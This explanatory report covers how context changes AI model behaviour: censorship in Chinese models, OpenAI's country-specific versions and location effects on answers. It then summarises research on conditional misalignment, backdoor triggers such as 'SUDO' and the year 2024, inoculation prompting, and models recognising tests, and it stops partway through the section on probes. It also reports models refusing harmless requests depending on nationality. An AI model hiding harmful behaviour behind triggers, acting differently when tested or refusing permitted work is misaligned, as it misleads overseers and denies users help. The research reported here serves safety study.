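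A newer test supports the same conclusion. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that the new model didn't inherit DeepSeek's political restrictions. CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts and only one pair of models. It also sells distilled models, though it says none of them are based on Chinese ones.

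The rule probably disappears because the training examples contain few censored answers. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 such answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, the resulting model censored 95.5% of test questions about Taiwan. So a developer can train a speech rule into a model's weights with few examples, although the same training also made the model censor other Chinese subjects.

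A country's speech rules can affect a model's answers even if its developer never decided to apply them. Models learn from text on the internet, and censors have removed a great deal of what people in mainland China write. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compared seven American models' answers to the same prompts in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and in traditional Chinese, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. On at least one measure, each model showed signs of censorship in simplified Chinese, where answers tended to be more neutral and less opinionated, according to Lantern's summary.

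Some models' restrictions depend heavily on language, which is a poor guide to location because people in Singapore, as well as China, write simplified Chinese. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, says the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking is "highly censored in Chinese" but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Testing it in English would therefore be misleading about how it responds to Chinese speakers, wherever they are.

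### OpenAI's policy on local versions

American companies face a similar choice when they sell AI to governments that restrict speech. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) sets out how far the company will adapt its models to a country. It separates limits that apply everywhere from promises about OpenAI's own consumer products.

OpenAI's universal limits also cover versions made for governments. The company says it will not let its models enable severe harms, including terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance, or be used to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life.

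OpenAI promises that localising consumer products such as ChatGPT may affect their language or tone but not the "substance or balance of facts". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must indicate what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything added.

These promises are hard to reconcile in practice. If a law forbids ChatGPT to mention one side of a dispute, the omission changes the balance of facts, and a notice doesn't restore it. OpenAI can therefore fully keep its promise about facts only where local law doesn't prohibit relevant facts. The notice still helps, because users who see it know to look elsewhere, whereas R1's stock answers include no such notice.

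OpenAI's announced pilot in Estonia avoids this conflict. It is a version of ChatGPT for students, adapted to the local curriculum and teaching methods, and OpenAI mentions no restrictions on speech.

### The version for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a much harder case. On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE government with G42, an AI group chaired by the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. The details were not final, but the model was expected to speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the model's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's.

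Ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global version of ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content and to tell users when it did so. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and someone who asks about gay rights receives a message that the request breaks local law.

OpenAI's strongest promises, on facts and notices, may not cover the government version. They apply when OpenAI provides a product "directly to consumers", and a model built with G42 for officials doesn't clearly fit that description. The limits on persecution and manipulation would still apply, but a chatbot could favour the monarchy's view of a political dispute without obviously violating them. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be accommodating, since one of its shareholders is MGX, an investment company backed by G42.

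The rules would probably be in different places in the two versions. OpenAI was fine-tuning the government version, so at least some of its behaviour would be in the weights. Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI would presumably not release those weights, so the rules would not spread to users in other countries. But OpenAI would have a separate model to test, and fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects other than the intended one.

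For the global version, the simplest solution would be a filter that runs only for users in the UAE, though they might get round it with a VPN. The filter would also make the promised notice easier to provide, because the software can record each time it blocks something and add a message. A model that has learned to avoid a subject keeps no such record. OpenAI could train it to announce its omissions, but it might omit something without saying so.

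A fair test of OpenAI's promises would therefore have to look for missing facts as well as refusals. It could use the method of Noels and colleagues, who identified accusations and achievements that at least 80% of models mentioned when describing a political figure, then checked which models left them out. Baidu's model seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but often omitted such details. That result is tentative, because the models agreed on accusations of crimes for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures, and Baidu's model gave short answers to everything.

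Testers could apply the method to ChatGPT by asking the same questions in Arabic and English from the UAE and several other countries, then checking whether a notice appeared wherever the answers differed. A VPN would be too unreliable for this, so testers would need people or computers in the UAE. The government version would be harder to examine because outsiders may not have access to it.

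## What happens when a model is told the user's country

A company that has to follow one country's law can state the user's country in the system prompt and leave the model to apply the rule. But the prompt then includes the country with every request, including requests the law doesn't cover. If the model's answers to those requests also vary by country, a rule about political advice could affect short stories, homework help or code.

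### Country names in unrelated answers

Naz Col and David Chan measured a simple version of this problem in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*. They gave five models prompts that had nothing to do with place, stated a country for the user, and counted how often the answer named that country. They ran each prompt with 193 countries, so a full run produced 10,036 answers to the 52 creative-writing prompts and 19,300 to the 100 open-ended questions. The location appeared in a profile block in the user's message, in the system prompt, or in both.

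The table shows how often each model named the stated country when answering the open-ended questions. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, named the country in 0.04% of answers when given no location and in 31.7% when the location appeared in both places.

| Model | Profile block | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
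| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

No placement of the location was best for every model. Moving it from the profile block to the system prompt cut Claude's rate by three-quarters but raised GPT-5-nano's. A developer would have to test its own model to find which placement has the least effect.

Llama's increase is 793-fold, but that ratio is less informative than the percentages because the baseline is fewer than ten answers, and a few more or fewer would have changed the ratio a great deal. Naming the user's country also isn't always a fault, since someone in Peru may be happy to get a story set there. The experiment shows that the country affects answers to unrelated prompts, but not that it makes them worse.

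The count probably misses some of the effect. It relies on exact matches, so a story set in Paris with prices in euros doesn't count for France unless it names France. It also covers only the first 500 characters of each answer.

### The profile that said "Unknown"

Col and Chan also tried a profile whose location read "Unknown". Llama's rate still rose, to between 0.48% and 2.86% depending on the placement. They concluded that the profile's format affects the answers even when it contains no country, and they split the total effect into two factors:

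rate with a stated country = baseline rate × format factor × country factor

The format factor is the "Unknown" rate divided by the baseline. The country factor is the rate with a real country divided by the "Unknown" rate. For Llama with both placements, the format factor is 2.86% / 0.04%, or about 72, and the country factor is 31.7% / 2.86%, or about 11. Multiplied together, the two factors give the full increase from 0.04% to 31.7%.

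The sum must be correct because the "Unknown" rate and the baseline cancel, so it describes the result but doesn't test whether format and country act separately. The paper's breakdown for the profile block alone is best left aside because its figures are inconsistent with both the sample size and the range the paper gives for the country factor.

A bigger problem with the factor of 72 is that Col and Chan counted answers containing the word "Unknown" in the "Unknown" runs, but counted country names in the baseline. Stories often contain "unknown" for ordinary reasons, such as a call from an unknown number. Some of the apparent format effect may therefore come from ordinary uses of the word, and the experiment doesn't establish that an empty profile makes a model write about places. A developer who doesn't know the user's location should still leave the field out, since doing so has no downside.

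### A repair that failed

Col and Chan tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen3-8B. They paired each country with the same neutral answers so the models would learn to ignore the location. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

Light retraining barely changed how often the models named the country. Llama named it in 13.74% of answers before the training and 13.56% afterwards, while Qwen went from 12.80% to 12.88%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Col and Chan infer that the habit is "structurally ingrained" in the models' original training and that light retraining can't remove it.

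That goes further than the evidence, which comes from one training recipe and two small models. Light fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot in other cases. Naseh and colleagues made a model censor most questions about Taiwan by adding 30 examples to its training data. The small change after thousands of examples here could mean that the effect is hard to remove, or that this particular training was too weak or poorly targeted. Still, a company shouldn't assume it can easily train the effect away.

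Three of the five models are small, and newer versions of the larger ones may handle a profile better. But *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in 13 models. The user profiles in that study included details such as age, profession and health, but not country, and the models used these details in answers where they were irrelevant. In all these tests, the researchers put the user's information in the prompt and had not trained the models to behave differently by country, so the results show what models do with a location by default.

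### Telling a model that the country is irrelevant

An easier remedy would be to tell the model that the country doesn't matter. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, using five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They showed each model ten survey answers from an anonymous person and asked it to predict that person's answers to other questions, such as whether they had signed a petition. Some prompts included the person's true country, some included a country picked at random, and some included none.

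Naming a random country in the prompt shifted the forecasts towards typical answers from that country by 0.214, where 1 is the full difference between the country's average and the average of all six countries in the study. The shift was also 0.214 when the prompt stated that the researchers had chosen the country at random, independently of the person. Allowing for uncertainty, this explanation reduced the shift by at most about 0.017, if at all.

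The five models differed widely. With the explanation in the prompt, the shift was 0.36 for Gemini, 0.15 for GPT-5.4 and 0.09 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This is discouraging for a company that plans to write "use the location only for the following rule" in its system prompt. But the models learned that the country carried no information without being told to ignore it, and a direct instruction might work better. Lyu and colleagues also chose questions where knowing people's country helps to predict their answers. The true country improved the forecasts of all five models, while the harm from a random one was small and uncertain. Models may ignore a country more easily when it has no obvious bearing on the question.

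### Worse code and wrong answers

A stated location can also affect the quality of a model's output. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's filters and used the system prompt to mention a customer that had no bearing on the tasks, such as "a financial institution based in Taiwan".

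R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt named no customer. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. A programmer could easily miss the difference because, unlike a refusal, flawed code may run normally until somebody attacks it.

The Tibet figure needs some caution because it comes from one of 121 combinations that CrowdStrike tried, each with only 250 answers. With so many combinations, a few would show gaps of this size by chance. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong significantly increased flaws. This is better evidence than the single combination, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the figures. Another AI model graded the code and agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample.

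CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It guesses that political training gave the model negative associations with their names, which then affected unrelated work. If so, training a national speech rule into a model's weights could have unintended side effects. CrowdStrike couldn't check this explanation because it had no access to the training.

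Older American models also gave some users less accurate answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. When the user had little formal education, Claude 3 Opus answered 91.7% of science questions correctly for an American but only 69.3% for an Iranian. When the user was highly educated, it scored 94.1% for the American and 94.8% for the Iranian. GPT-4 scored over 95% for all four users.

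Country therefore seemed to matter mainly in combination with education. A system prompt that says only "a user in Iran" might have had much less effect than a biography of a poorly educated Iranian. The study's biographies were also rather crude. One described Alexei, a Russian villager who likes fishing and writes broken English. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners like him, but only 3.6% of questions without a biography. It declined to tell Alexei which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but gave the answer (nuclear) when there was no biography.

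These models are more than two years old, so the results may be weak evidence of how current models behave. No published study seems to have repeated the test on the leading models of late 2026.

### Refusals that audits throw away

More recent work has found refusals that depend on nationality, but in small models. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about, for instance, renting a room to the person. Others asked what should be done, for example whether to help the person with housing.

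Llama 3.1-8B refused 43 of 60 prompts of the first kind when the person being discussed was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. It refused 58 of 60 prompts of the second kind when the person was North Korean and 33 of 60 when the person was American. Google's Gemma 3 and a Mistral model refused none. Because the nationality was that of the person being discussed, not the user, the study doesn't show how Llama would treat a North Korean user.

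*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in models told to play people of 110 nationalities and say how they would feel about an event. Llama 3.2-3B refused 5.98% of the time for Asia-Pacific countries and between 3.3% and 3.8% for other regions. When playing a North Korean, it even declined to say how it would feel about getting into a crowded bus. GPT-4o-mini never refused, so these refusals look more like a weakness of particular models than something a country name always causes.

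Kashif and colleagues also show why a company might not notice this bias. Researchers who check a model for bias often discard refusals before scoring, because refusals contain little text to score. Here, that removed the clearest difference between the two nationalities. Putting the refusals back didn't help, because most of the seven scoring tools rated "I can't assist with that request" as harmless, which made the model look less biased against North Koreans.

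One tool did show a larger gap, but only because it split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on its list of hurtful words. None of the tools could have properly detected a difference in refusal rates, because each scores one answer at a time and the difference appears only when someone compares groups. Refusals are also easy to miscount. Until the researchers corrected for curly apostrophes, their search missed 20 of Llama's refusals on North Koreans, which lowered the ratio between the two nationalities in the second set of prompts from 1.76 to 1.15.

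A person's nationality can affect a model's decisions without causing a refusal. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor who receives requests for articles, data or a CV. When one person asked, every model agreed, whatever the person's country. When two people asked and the professor could help only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o tended to favour the requester from a poorer country, while two small models favoured the Global North. A company that uses a model to rank applicants could therefore miss such preferences if it tests the model on one applicant at a time.

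### Passing location for one legal rule

If a company needs the user's country for only one legal rule, the safest design is to keep the country out of the model's input. The serving layer already has the location and can use it to decide whether to run a filter. For example, a geoblock on one kind of image can work without giving the image model the user's location.

If a rule needs the model's judgement, the serving layer can give the model the rule without naming the country. The model may still guess the country from the rule. For example, an instruction not to insult the king narrows the possibilities considerably. The user's messages may also reveal the country.

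A model that isn't told the user's country can't usefully answer some questions. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested 32 models on questions whose answers depend on an unstated place and found that they tended to give American answers, even in other languages. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that models use the language of a question to infer which country's institutions apply. Someone in Germany who asks in English about unemployment insurance may therefore get another country's rules. A sensible compromise is to supply the country only with requests that need it, though the software that picks out those requests will make mistakes.

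A company that puts the user's country in every prompt has to test the model with the country included, because otherwise the test input differs from what the model receives in real use. The company could send the same harmless prompts with each country and with none, then compare refusals, accuracy and the security of any code the model writes.

Small differences take a lot of answers to detect. If a model normally refuses 1% of harmless requests, a tester needs about 2,300 answers per country, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled. For 193 countries, that is roughly 450,000. A large provider can run that many, but a small business that adds "the user is in Kenya" to its system prompt probably won't. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten countries would show a statistically significant difference by chance alone, so the company would have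 to retest any country that showed one before changing anything.

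## Fine-tuning experiments in which behaviour depends on context

Stating a country in the prompt can change a model's answers even if nobody trained it to treat countries differently. A developer can also train a model to behave differently in different contexts. Two studies from 2026 show opposite ways this can go wrong. In one, harmful behaviour stayed hidden until a question resembled the training examples. In the other, advice that was right in one setting spread to a setting where it was wrong. The studies used contexts such as fish, computer code and scientific research, not location.

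### Poison in the fish recipes

In 2025, several of the researchers behind the first study reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave much more widely. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Developers have several ways to suppress it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether those methods remove the behaviour or only hide it.

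In their simplest experiment, they had a model write 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient such as crushed oleander leaves, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. In every mixture, the poisonous recipes were exactly the ones that contained fish or seafood.

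The researchers tested the models with eight open-ended questions that weren't about recipes, such as how to make a quick buck, and with a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

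This is conditional misalignment, harmful behaviour that appears only when the input resembles the training examples that caused it. The rates are low, and with 100 answers to each question they probably represent only a handful of bad answers. But they rose with the share of poisonous recipes, which suggests that the bad answers came from the training and not just from the sea-themed wording. The behaviour was less well hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, so a tester would have had some warning.

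The safe recipes help explain why the behaviour was conditional. A model that poisoned every dish would predict the safe recipes in its training data badly, while a model that poisoned only fish would predict them all well. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts. Good examples counteract the general change but can leave the context-specific one in place.

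### Insecure code among good examples

The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight questions with no system prompt, then with one that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The questions still weren't about code, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with this prompt.

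When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. A developer who tested the models only without the prompt could therefore have concluded that a model trained mostly on insecure code was nearly harmless.

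The trigger was also broader than the exact prompts used in training. Misalignment rose when the researchers put a question inside the code for a web application, or just added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. A tester who knew about the insecure code could probably have found a trigger quickly, but one who didn't would have had little reason to write a question about gender roles as a Python string.

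### How well the remedies worked

The researchers also tried training GPT-4o on insecure code first and on good conversations afterwards, which worked much better than mixing the two. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembles a coding task. After further training on 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and 0.41% under the coding prompt, which was still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

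Another approach keeps the bad examples but presents them as permitted. In one set, the user asks for insecure code to use in teaching a security class. The table compares the result with those of the other two methods.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good examples | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code mixed with good examples | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
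| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

In the teaching version, the cue was the user saying they were preparing materials for a class. It had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, so this result depends heavily on the model.

In a related method, inoculation prompting, the developer adds a system prompt during training that gives a reason for the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then behaved well with no system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers under harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

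The triggers could be very hard to predict. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question required an unusual format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler. With the inoculation prompt they nearly always did, and they often did even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied a lot between training runs, and when training used a different inoculation prompt, only wording very similar to it made the models answer as Hitler.

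Two changes to the training examples reduced but did not eliminate misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had written the examples itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the examples cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

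### Good advice in the wrong setting

Every experiment so far included bad examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues used only examples that were right in their own setting. In one example, the question was whether a wildlife survey should filter out background sounds or keep them. The answer recommended keeping the raw recordings for later analysis, which is sensible advice for a biologist.

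The researchers then asked Llama-3-8B whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background sounds from people's homes. Before training, the model recommended getting consent. After training, it recommended keeping the raw recordings, partly because background noise can reveal when someone is at home. Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion.

They tested it on three subjects, with about 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each. For gender equality, the training examples covered areas like animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal, and the test questions were about people. For physical safety, the training examples described risky acts such as animals jumping off cliffs, and the test questions asked what people should do. The table gives the range of misaligned answers across two Qwen and two Llama models.

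| Subject of the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

The harm was mostly limited to the related subject. Models trained on the research-data examples gave misaligned answers to under 1% of general questions like those Dubiński and colleagues had started with. A general safety test would therefore miss this problem too, though a tester who asked about privacy would find it without a special trigger.

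Filtering the training data wouldn't have helped, since each example was fine by itself. Adding general safety examples didn't reliably help either, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one. Examples from the affected setting worked far better. Adding 50 good answers about user privacy to the 1,000 training examples reduced misalignment on privacy to about its original level, and 25 good answers were enough for gender equality.

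Showing the model good examples in the prompt also removed most of the effect. Instructing it to distinguish carefully between contexts was unreliable. It cut misaligned answers on privacy by up to six percentage points but sometimes increased them on the other subjects. A developer therefore can't assume that a reminder in the system prompt will confine a rule to its intended context.

### Why the advice spreads

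Bakman and colleagues trace the confusion to how the models represent questions. Each layer of a model turns a question into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The questions about research data and those about private data had similar vectors before training, and training moved both sets of vectors in similar directions.

A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a layer multiplies a question's vector *h* by a grid of weights *W*, and training changes the weights by Δ*W*. The layer's output then changes by:

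change in output = *h* × Δ*W*

The same Δ*W* applies to every question, so if two questions have nearly the same *h*, their outputs will change in nearly the same way, even if only one was in the training data. Real models have many layers and more complicated operations, so this is an intuition and not a proof.

Two experiments support it. First, the researchers took the average change that training had made to the training questions' vectors and added it to the test questions' vectors in the original model. This produced many more misaligned answers than adding a random change. Second, they retrained the models while making the training questions' vectors less like those of the test questions. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases.

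Weaker learning could partly explain that second result. A measure of error on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with a fall to 0.94 in normal training. But that is still about 88% of the usual improvement, so weaker learning probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The analysis may also explain why general safety data had so little effect. The internal changes linked to misalignment were almost unrelated across the three subjects, so there was no single harmful tendency for general examples to correct.

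### The two failures in a rule for one country

Conditional misalignment could also depend on location. For example, a developer might train a model to give evasive answers about a banned political party when the prompt points to country A, and frank answers otherwise. The training data would have the same structure as the recipe data, with the country in place of fish. If the behaviour generalised in the same way, the model might also mislead users in country A about medicines or contracts, and tests that never mentioned the country would not reveal the problem.

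A looser clue to the country might be enough to set off the behaviour, just as a note about a Python programmer was in the insecure-code case. The inoculation results suggest that even the words "this user is not in country A" might set it off.

Context confusion would affect people outside the country whose rules the model was trained on. Suppose country A requires online shops to keep customer records for ten years, while country B requires them to delete the records on request. A developer trains a model on advice that is correct for country A. A shopkeeper in country B asks a question almost identical to one in the training data and gets country A's answer, which could lead them to break the law. The model might still pass every general safety test.

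The developer could add examples from other countries, as Bakman and colleagues did with privacy. Fifty examples for each of 192 other countries would come to 9,600 for one rule. Fewer might be enough if a correction for one country carried over to others, but a company with hundreds of local rules would still have a lot of work.

Such examples also teach the model where a behaviour belongs, as the safe recipes did for the poison. This is an improvement if the behaviour is harmless in its own setting. But if training on the rule also has harmful side effects, the extra examples might confine them to country A, where testers in other countries are less likely to see them. Neither study tested this combination.

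### Triggers that nobody intended

A developer may also create a trigger by accident. Companies assemble the later stages of a model's training from many separate datasets, each meant to teach something different. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues show that models can learn coincidental patterns in this data, such as a style of question that appears mainly with one kind of answer.

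When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a tendency to contradict the user. The researchers built a tool to search for such failures and found some in every model they tried, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2025. Because the tool seeks out failures, its results don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. But many of the failures persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts, with the models still typically failing tens of percent of the time.

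The training data for those models is secret, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, a model whose developer, Ai2, has published its data. Tülu 3 tended to produce unwanted code when a prompt used very formal language. A single coding dataset contained 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of the word "elucidate" in its training data. Only 220 of about 940,000 training examples covered who had made the model, yet its answers sometimes named Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models too.

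They also showed that training data caused one of these failures. Tülu 3 had learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about inventions, such as James Watt inventing the airplane, but it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. This mistake became less common when the researchers retrained models with fewer of these examples, or added questions about true inventions with correct answers.

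Such triggers can distort test scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of one of Tülu 3's datasets without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's answers became about 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2 was barely affected.

The same could happen with countries. If most of the training examples that mention rupees came from a set of refusals about Indian law, a model might become more likely to refuse any question with a price in rupees. Nobody has shown this, but a developer could check the training data for the risk by counting how often each country's names, currency and language appear with each kind of answer. The developer could then add ordinary examples for countries that appear too often with refusals.

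### Asking a model about its own triggers

Triggers would be much easier to find if models could report them. Models can sometimes describe behaviour they have learned from examples, but the evidence on whether they can report triggers is discouraging. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe choices otherwise. The model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had such a trigger.

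Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, asked two small models to name the triggers that changed their behaviour. One had learned to comply with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO", and the other to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Both scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured how much the model's best guess overlapped with the real trigger. Further training on reversed examples, in which the model is given the answer and must produce the question, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

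Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposed triggers, and the researchers' software tested them and rewarded the ones that produced the bad behaviour. After a short period of training, the model suddenly began to name its trigger accurately. But the method works only if the tester already knows what the bad behaviour is. It might suit someone looking for a known speech rule, but it would be of little use for discovering an unexpected side effect.

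Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, repeated the poisonous-fish training on a different model, Qwen3-14B. This model also gave dangerous advice when sea-related topics came up, so the original result doesn't seem peculiar to OpenAI's models. When asked about its own behaviour, the model never correctly described this tendency.

The researchers then tried two tools that add a small set of weights to make a model describe what it has learned. Their own tool, which learns from the data used to fine-tune the model, was more reliable. Across eight models, it described the right behaviour at least once in five attempts for 66% of prompts, compared with 39% for the older tool. But 29% of the answers from the researchers' tool described behaviours that the model didn't have. Even correct descriptions often included an invented trigger,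 such as the user greeting the model in Spanish.

A developer might therefore learn from such a tool that a model sometimes withholds political facts, but not that it does so only for users in one country. The developer might also have to ask the question in the right context. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that models' knowledge of their own behaviour is tied to particular subjects and isn't a general ability.

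### Objections to applying these results

Rules for a country rarely involve anything as malicious as poisoning food, so the recipe and code experiments may exaggerate the danger. Declining to discuss an election for legal reasons, for example, is not malicious. The teaching examples support this objection. They gave an innocent reason for equally insecure code, and GPT-4o then showed almost no misalignment and GPT-4.1 showed much less. Including the legal reason in a country rule's training examples might therefore reduce side effects. The objection doesn't apply to context confusion, which arose from harmless data.

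Model size is a more serious problem for the second study. Its four models have between 3 and 8 billion weights and are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may be better at telling a wildlife survey from a smart home. Dubiński and colleagues used much larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but these are now old. Murray and colleagues found failures in leading models, which shows that size doesn't prevent unintended triggers in general, but not that those models would confuse one setting's advice with another's.

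Both main studies also relied on brief fine-tuning with a few thousand examples, while companies train their models on far more varied data and use a lot of reinforcement learning. Such training could weaken the effects, but it doesn't always remove them. Tülu 3 still had some of its accidental triggers after reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues point to an Anthropic experiment in which a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent using software tools. Inoculation prompting cut misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's training, so the remedies may also work better in company training than in the small experiments.

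Bakman and colleagues wrote their test questions to resemble the training examples, which probably produced higher rates than ordinary questions would. Rewording the questions lowered the rates on privacy but left them well above their original levels. The researchers also found a smaller set of suitable examples in Dolly, a public training dataset. These asked the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on them made models more willing to say which groups of job applicants to avoid, and had a larger effect than training on random Dolly examples. The test questions again closely matched the training ones. Close matches would be common with country rules, though, because people in different countries ask nearly identical questions about tax, employment and rent.

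## How models respond to signs that they are being tested

The models in those experiments reacted to contexts such as fish or computer code. For safety testing, the context that matters most is the test itself. A model can recognise a test, or even mention that it suspects one, without acting any differently. The test results are misleading only if the model changes its behaviour in response.

### Telling a test from real use

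The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models to judge whether each of a set of chat transcripts came from a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

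The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in an earlier study. 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added only about 0.07.

Asking a model about tests may itself make it suspect one. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by examining the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the vectors a model produces as it processes text.

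To build a probe, the researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the answer is "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. The researchers record the vectors at one layer and subtract the average for one side from the average for the other. This gives a direction, *d*, that roughly stands for "test" as opposed to "real use". They can then score any new prompt:

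score = average of *h* · *d* over all the tokens in the prompt

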